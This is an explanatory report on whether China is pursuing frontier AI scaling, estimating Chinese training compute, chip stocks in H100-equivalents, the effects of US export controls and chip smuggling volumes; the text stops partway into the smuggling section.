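# Is China pursuing frontier AI scaling? How analysts assess Chinese AI compute, capability and intent

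## What would it mean for China to pursue frontier AI scaling?

Frontier AI scaling means seeking the most capable AI models by greatly increasing the computing power, data and money used to develop them. The largest American technology companies do this openly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Analysts disagree about whether China is doing the same. Chinese companies train large models and give many of them away, and a few of their founders talk of matching human intelligence. But US export controls restrict the chips they can buy, and no public record shows how much computing power each developer has, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

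### Training and running a large model

A large language model is a neural network, made of simple computing units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights or parameters, store what the model has learned. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts this base model for use. Developers show it good examples, or let it attempt tasks and reward the better attempts. Rewards work especially well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answer. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every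 time somebody asks it something.

Compute is the computing power that these stages use. Analysts count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives figures for a model trained by the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took 2.66 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took only 5,000. The standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the run and predict 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The largest runs anywhere probably passed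 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, more than thirty times as much, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a digest of the expert report.

### Why more compute has tended to help

A bigger network can represent more patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to find, but both increase the computation needed for training. Researchers have found that prediction error falls quite regularly as compute grows, a relationship they call scaling laws, and over the past decade most gains in capability came from larger training runs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80–90% of the performance differences among frontier models to higher training compute. Skill mattered much more among smaller models in the same study, where some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others.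 If that is right, a skilled developer with few chips can build a good model but will have trouble building the best one. The percentages are bound to be rough, because the companies with the most compute can also hire many of the best researchers, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Algorithmic improvements may need large amounts of compute to deliver their full benefit. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the measured progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023. One is the move to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and the other is a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both save more compute as training runs get larger. This result is extrapolated from smaller experiments, but it is evidence against the idea that better algorithms can simply replace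 chips.

Since early 2025, however, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, when "reasoning" models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research group Epoch AI, found that the best score on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, a change that roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. A developer can therefore scale without making its model larger, and anyone who looks only at pre-training FLOP will miss part of the effort.

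### Large models that use only a part of themselves

Model size can also overstate training compute. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers build mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a large set of small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few that score highest. The parameters used to process a token, called active parameters, determine most of the training compute because the unselected experts do no arithmetic. The engineering difficulty is spreading the work evenly across the experts. DeepSeek handled this by lowering the routing scores of overloaded experts after each training step and raising those of underused ones.

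DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. According to the paper *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and its router chooses 16 of 896 experts for each token. K3 is more than four times as large as DeepSeek-V3 by total parameters but just under three times as large by active parameters, which is the ratio to use when comparing compute per token. Using only some of the experts for each token reduces arithmetic but not memory, since the chips must still hold all of them. Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked systems of 64 chips or more.

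Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Analysts can therefore count the parameters and run their own tests. But calculating the training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which cannot be determined from the weights.

### Counting unlike chips

China's stock of AI chips consists of Nvidia products, some slowed down to comply with US rules, and domestic chips of varying quality. Analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100e as its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Eight-bit numbers are imprecise but good enough for much AI work. Huawei's Ascend 910C does not natively support FP8, the 8-bit format for decimal numbers, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's instead.

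The counts in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, draw on Epoch AI's data and imply the following conversions.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 0.15 | about 670,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | about 300,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | about 130,000 |
| Nvidia H100, or the H800 made for China | 1 | 100,000 |
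| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | about 40,000 |

A buyer would need a little over three Ascend 910Cs to match the rated performance of one B200, which agrees with the threefold gap in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

The unit measures performance only on paper. It ignores memory, though a model producing text spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory and relatively little calculating with them. The H20 scores only 0.15, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference because Nvidia gave it unusually fast memory. The unit also leaves out software quality and the speed of the links between chips, which matters when thousands of them have to train one model in step. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers concluded the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, although its specifications imply 77%.

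ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100e. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, tightly linked in a handful of data centres. The other has about 7 million, mostly weak and scattered. The essay concludes that only the first can train the next generation of frontier models. The example assumes that the second country's chips are scattered as well as weak, so it doesn't isolate the effect of weak chips. It mainly shows that a country's total compute is a poor guide to whether it can train frontier models. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Epoch AI says this is arguably the area where Huawei competes best.

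### The actors

The Chinese state acts through several bodies. The Communist Party's leadership sets priorities, ministries and local governments fund projects and computing centres, and regulators license chatbots before the public can use them.

Four large technology companies matter most. Alibaba sells cloud computing, develops the Qwen models and designs some of its own chips. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and a cloud business. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, also builds models and rents out computing power. Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and phones, is China's leading designer of AI chips.

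The start-ups include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). DeepSeek grew out of the investment firm High-Flyer and became famous worldwide in early 2025. Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai makes the GLM series.

Epoch AI keeps public databases of models, chips and data centres. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute test AI models, including Chinese ones. Washington think tanks such as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Brookings and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) publish estimates and policy advice, often in the same document. ChinaTalk also publishes some of both.

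### Means, conduct and intent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described it as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities, while others use the term only for systems that surpass people at essentially everything. Even with an agreed definition, the phrase "China is racing to AGI" combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others. The first is that some Chinese developer can assemble enough chips, power, data and money for a frontier-scale training run. The second is that Chinese developers are putting much more compute into each generation of models. The third is that the government or the companies are aiming at AGI.

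A country can have enough chips for frontier scaling without using them for it. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI. The Skeptic pointed out that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but that they were spread across many small clusters and often underused. The Skeptic took the lack of a giant cluster as a sign of weak conviction, while the Believer attributed it to a chip shortage caused by export controls.

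Barath Harithas argued in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that a country's total compute matters less than whether a single laboratory can concentrate enough of it. He projected that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States, but judged that China could still match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. The argument about concentration is sound, but the chip count overstates China's computing power. Some 1.9 million of the 4.6 million were H20s and a similar planned chip, and an H20 has about a seventh of an H100's arithmetic performance.

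A company may scale without caring about AGI, because better models attract customers for coding assistants and cloud services. Brookings describes Chinese firms as rushing to build world-class models while talking much less about AGI than American firms do, with Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions.

A company can intend to build frontier AI without having the compute to do it. Liang has said of DeepSeek, "Our destination is AGI". But Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that compute shortages were holding back the Chinese AI companies its writer toured, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. We also can't infer the government's aims from a founder's. Beijing has its own priorities, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean just general-purpose AI.

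Moonshot's launch post for K3 shows how easily claims about compute and model size can be confused. Kimi (2026) described K3 as part of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier", which sounds like a claim about compute. As evidence, Moonshot said that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months, which is a claim about total parameters. Moonshot also acknowledged that K3 trailed the strongest American models overall.

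### What outsiders have to go on

Model papers are the most direct evidence of what developers do. A good one gives active parameters, tokens and chip-hours, so anyone can check the arithmetic. But it covers only what the developer chooses to include. For example, DeepSeek's well-known cost of $5.576 million for V3 assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excludes all earlier research and trial runs.

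Analysts assessing China's means to scale start with company accounts. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's reported AI computing revenue among chip types, using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips. This method could be checked after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipments outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation, compared with Huang's figure of 4 million, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation, compared with his 3 million. The larger error, about 15%, is respectable, but Huawei offers no comparable accounts, so Epoch AI has to combine other analysts' estimates for its chips. Customs records and teardowns fill some gaps. For instance, a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea.

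Companies don't report smuggled chips in their accounts, so analysts have to rely on indictments and press investigations, and a single new case can change their estimates substantially. ChinaTalk had estimated that the equivalent of 240,000 H100s was smuggled into China in 2025. It raised that figure to 312,000, with a 90% interval from 176,000 to 565,000, after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips there.

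Satellite images can show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which analysts can use to estimate roughly the most hardware it could hold. The images don't show whose chips are inside or how heavily they are used. Harithas suggested that China might hide large clusters within energy-intensive sites such as aluminium smelters, but he named no case.

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions and tasks that measure what a model can do. A high score is weak evidence of scaling, because a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and get close to the frontier with far less compute than the leader used. The score may also overstate the model's practical ability if the training data included the test questions.

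Analysts judge intent mainly from policy texts, speeches and budgets, which leave much open to interpretation. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, and its chairman spoke of large models as a pillar of national security. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate took this as a commitment to AGI. The Skeptic noted that the money was also meant for robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

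## How much compute goes into training Chinese frontier models?

Outsiders can estimate the compute used in a training run from two or three numbers, which Chinese developers publish more often than American ones do. One standard method uses the model's size and the amount of training data, and another uses the chips and the hours they ran. Where a developer publishes enough for both, analysts can check one estimate against the other.

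### Two ways to size a training run

The token method multiplies active parameters by training tokens and then by 6. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process a token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. It then has to work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about 4 more. With DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives:

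6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The formula omits some work, such as comparing tokens with one another and routing them to experts. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, therefore treats the formula's results as order-of-magnitude estimates. Estimates for V3 differ by much less than an order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 2.9 × 10²⁴ quoted earlier is about an eighth lower than the result here.

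The chip-hour method multiplies the chips' running time by their peak speed and by their utilisation, meaning here the share of peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic. Chips fall well short of their peak because they wait for memory and for each other. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If utilisation was about a third, the two methods agree:

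2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 33% is the value that makes the answers match, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The value is still plausible. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, assumes 15–35% for pre-training on H800s. DeepSeek's reported hours were therefore enough for the run it described. The check can't rule out a less efficient run that took longer than DeepSeek reported, since at 15% the same work would have needed about 6 million hours.

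The choice of peak speed also matters. DeepSeek trains in 8-bit arithmetic, for which Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, putting V3's utilisation at about 22%. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and had to guess the rest could defend any estimate from 1.5 to 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The token method is therefore better when a developer publishes the token count.

### Kimi K3 and the missing token count

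Nobody outside can apply the chip-hour method to Kimi K3, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, disclosed neither the chips it used nor the hours they ran. It did not publish the number of training tokens either. Cunningham filled the gap with the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reported for its LongCat 2.0 model. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, that gives:

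6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Cunningham's published estimate is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth higher than the formula's result. The difference may allow for work that the formula omits, and it is small compared with the uncertainty about tokens. K3's predecessor provides a low case. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for a model with 32 billion active parameters.

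| Assumed tokens for K3 | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion (same as Kimi K2) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 |
| 25 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 |
| 35 trillion (same as LongCat 2.0) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 |
| 160 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 30 |

The last row shows that K3's pre-training would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only if Moonshot used more than ten times as many tokens as it did a year earlier, which seems very unlikely. Moonshot is also unlikely to have cut the token count, so the low case is a reasonable floor.

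The same arithmetic puts K2 at about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the figure of 35 trillion tokens is right, Moonshot increased its pre-training compute about sevenfold in the year between K2 and K3. The increase in active parameters, which Moonshot has disclosed, would by itself have more than tripled compute. This is fairly good evidence that at least one Chinese developer is putting much more compute into each generation.

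Errors in the active parameter count matter as much as errors in the token count. Before Moonshot disclosed K3's active parameter count, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated it at 50 billion, which would have halved the compute estimate. Using all 2.8 trillion parameters would give 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 27 times too much. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but only 49 billion active ones, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. On an assumed 35 trillion tokens, its training would have needed about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of K3's total. *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the launch in October, but that model's total parameter count is also not enough to estimate its training compute.

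### Epoch AI's estimates and the growth trend

Epoch AI gives each of its compute estimates a confidence label. The table shows a selection of these estimates for models released up to the end of 2025. Cunningham also estimates compute for two Chinese models from 2026, K3 and LongCat, and puts LongCat at 1.0 × 10²⁵.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
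| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
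| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |

Five of the six Chinese models were trained with between 3 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the estimates are right, even Qwen3-Max, the largest, used less compute than GPT-4 did two and a half years earlier. The gap in compute with American models of the same year depends heavily on which ones are compared. GPT-5 used about 4 times as much as Qwen3-Max and 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, while Grok 4 used about 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max and 120 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking.

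The largest American figures are for xAI models, which may not be typical. Epoch AI lists no compute figure for Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, so the table's figures for the American frontier are mostly xAI's, plus a speculative estimate for OpenAI. GPT-5 scored higher on Epoch AI's capability index than Grok 4, the largest American run, with roughly an eighth of the estimated compute.

The best study of the trend over time is Epoch AI's, which uses a January 2025 snapshot of its database. Epoch took the ten largest models by training compute at each date, separately for China and the rest of the world, and kept the language and multimodal ones, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. At the Chinese rate, developers there would have needed about two years to reach the level others had already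 reached.

It is more certain that China's training compute has grown more slowly than how much more slowly. Counting only the single largest model at each date, Epoch AI got annual growth of 3.1-fold for China against 4.2-fold, and a different statistical model gave 3.5-fold against 4.3-fold. China was slower each time, but the ratio between the two sides widens by about two-thirds each year at the original rates and by less than a quarter at the last pair. Epoch AI also had to infer the compute of 11 important models from their benchmark scores, though it found that leaving them out made little difference.

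The study is now almost two years old. If K3 was trained on 35 trillion tokens, training compute grew about 3.3-fold a year from DeepSeek-V3 to K3, close to the old Chinese trend. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on the starting point. From Qwen3-Max to K3, compute grew only about 1.5-fold in ten months.

### Are American runs ten times larger?

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This complicates the conclusion the table above would otherwise support, that American developers use ten or more times as much compute per run as Chinese developers. Kaplan's co-founder Sam McCandlish added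 that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

K3, at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is within a factor of five of that ceiling, and many Claude models were well below it. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026), notes McCandlish's clarification that the Claude figure includes post-training, whereas the K3 estimate covers only pre-training, so the true ratio may be smaller. K3 could have used ten times less compute than most of the year's Claude models only if it used no more tokens than K2. LongCat, at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could still have used up to ten times less compute than a Claude model near the ceiling.

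"Most" allows for exceptions, which could well be the most important models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same thread that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. He considered 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5, which would be about 14 times the figure for K3, but this is a guess. He had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models trained on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, and he cut that to about 25,000 after the disclosure. Outside estimates of American runs are apparently no more reliable than those of Chinese runs, and often less so, because American companies publish neither parameter counts nor token counts.

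Anthropic has a policy interest in this disclosure. Several US laws regulate frontier models above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company wants to lower it to 10²⁵. Its case is stronger if capable models fall below the current threshold. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, and he acknowledged that the disclosure hurts Anthropic competitively. There is no obvious reason to disbelieve the figure. He also said that Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its peers, so the statement may not hold for OpenAI, Google or xAI.

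It is therefore still fair to say that xAI's 2025 models used about ten times as much compute per training run as Chinese ones, and the same may be true of the largest Claude models compared with K3. The evidence does not support extending that claim to American and Chinese models in general in 2026. The disclosure also shows that the older growth trend can be badly misleading. If training compute had grown 4.8-fold a year from GPT-4's level in March 2023, runs would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, some fifty times the ceiling that Kaplan gave for most Claude models.

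Kaplan expects that better algorithms could let a developer stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

### What the final run leaves out

Before the final training run that produces a named model, a developer tests designs at smaller scale, generates data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu measured how much this work adds for three companies. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research spending on compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted Epoch AI's FLOP estimates into dollars with the chip-hour formula, at a rental price of $1.50 to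 $3.00 per chip-hour. They assumed one quarter passed between the spending and a model's release.

| Company | Research spending on compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax share is uncertain because about 40% of the company's training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost has a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. All three figures are shares of spending. The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does.

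Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments because they can learn what works from the leader. MiniMax's share fits that idea and Z.ai's doesn't, so data from three companies can't settle the question. The figures do show that a developer needs several times as much compute as its final run uses. Cunningham likewise thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of a programme's compute. On that basis, the whole K3 programme would have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Moonshot would have needed a large cluster for many months.

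The American advantage looks largest in spending on research compute. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, a much wider gap than the one between K3 and most Claude models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to China, because Alibaba and ByteDance have far more money than either company and Z.ai's figure leaves out hardware it owns. Still, a company that can afford one large training run may not be able to afford the experiments needed to decide which large run to do.

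The token formula also leaves out post-training. That mattered little when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. But developers have since put more compute into post-training.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and its chips

DeepSeek-V3's reported cost of $5.576 million is the best-known case of people mistaking the cost of one training run for the cost of a whole programme. The figure covers only the final run's chip-hours at an assumed rental price, and all but about $0.25 million of it is for pre-training. It excludes earlier research and trial runs, salaries, chip purchases and the reasoning training for R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous a month after V3.

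The number is plausible as the cost of renting chips for one final run, and the two methods above support it, but it is far too low as the cost of developing V3. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of research compute as OpenAI's or MiniMax's, the total would have been roughly $25 million to $58 million, excluding staff and buildings.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for about 57 days in V3's final training run, but outside estimates of how many chips it owned are much higher. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon published the same total, but for Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, and cautioned that this did not mean 50,000 H100s. It estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s,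 with H20s making up much of the rest. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, so if that estimate is right, only the H100s would suggest a breach of US export rules.

The allegations that DeepSeek has had access to banned chips rest largely on unnamed sources. In June 2025 Reuters quoted a US official who said that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the claim. If V3 had been trained partly on H100s, that would matter a good deal for export controls, but it would barely change the compute estimate, because the H800 has the same peak speed.

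According to a leaked transcript from July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for running models but too generous for training them. He concludes that these accelerators could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, and that DeepSeek still appears to keep its Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

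## How do foreign AI chips reach Chinese developers under US export controls?

Foreign chips reach Chinese developers by three routes. Chinese companies buy chips that US export controls allow, smugglers bring in chips that the controls forbid, and developers rent chips in data centres outside China. ChinaTalk estimates that legal purchases account for about 460,000 H100 equivalents, smuggling for 452,000 and rentals for 1 million. The estimate for legal purchases is the most reliable, and the one for rentals is the least reliable because cloud companies disclose almost nothing about who rents their chips.

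### What each rule took off the market

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. It limited how fast a chip could calculate and exchange data with other chips, which stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia replaced them with the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast but exchange data more slowly. A year later BIS tightened the limit on calculation speed, which banned sales of both chips to China too. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20.

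In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to separately sold high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor. Nvidia could still sell the H20, which comes with its memory attached. The rule mainly hurt Chinese chip designers, who have to buy HBM for their own processors.

| Date | US action | What Chinese buyers lost or gained | What they turned to |
|---|---|---|---|
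| October 2022 | Limits on arithmetic and link speed | Lost the A100 and H100 | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Stricter limit on arithmetic | Lost the A800 and H800 | H20 |
| December 2024 | Control on separate HBM | Lost memory for Chinese-designed chips | Stockpiles and domestic memory |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Lost the H20 until July 2025 | Smuggled and domestic chips |
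| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Gained limited access to the H200 | – |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for large overseas rentals | Stand to lose rented chips | Too early to tell |

The US lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

### The legal count

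ChinaTalk adds up every foreign AI chip that Chinese buyers could legally import from 2020 onwards, using Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | about 1.97 million | about 463,000 |

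The 90% interval runs from 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share. Nvidia made the later chips only for China. ChinaTalk seems to convert the MI308X incorrectly, since it describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20 but counts it at 0.66 H100e, more than four times the H20's 0.15. Using 0.15 for both would lower the total by less than 4%.

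Nearly half of the legal total consists of H20s, which Chinese companies bought mainly for inference. Epoch AI estimates that they cost almost $18 billion, or roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent. In two of the smuggling cases described below, H100s cost about $25,000 each. Buying chips legally after October 2023 was therefore a very expensive way to get computing power for training.

### Licensed H200s and Beijing's reluctance

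ChinaTalk's count leaves out the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. President Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and BIS began reviewing applications individually in January 2026. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Each company may buy up to 100,000 chips, according to 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), so the ten could buy up to a million in total.

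Far fewer chips arrived. Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, said in mid-July that deliveries had begun in very limited numbers. By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each.

In the quarter Nvidia reported in August, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the two quarters come to at most about 130,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China, but did not say why.

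Beijing is one likely reason. A second Reuters report, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), cited two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large imports. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 chips would cost about $15 billion at the same assumed price. The figure may be too high, or Nvidia may have recorded the sales elsewhere or not yet recorded them. If the figure is right, Beijing was holding back more computing power than China had legally imported in the previous five years.

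The government has not banned the chip outright. The same report cites a July article in The Information, which said officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Beijing apparently accepts that domestic chips are not yet good enough for training. But a government that put frontier scaling first would presumably have let the chips in, so the restrictions are some evidence that self-reliance matters more to Beijing.

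Chinese companies seem to want the chips much more than their government does. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US still bars, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with US export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them all, the orders will be worth about twice as much as all of China's H20 purchases.

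### What the smuggling cases show

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. It starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two companies account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power.

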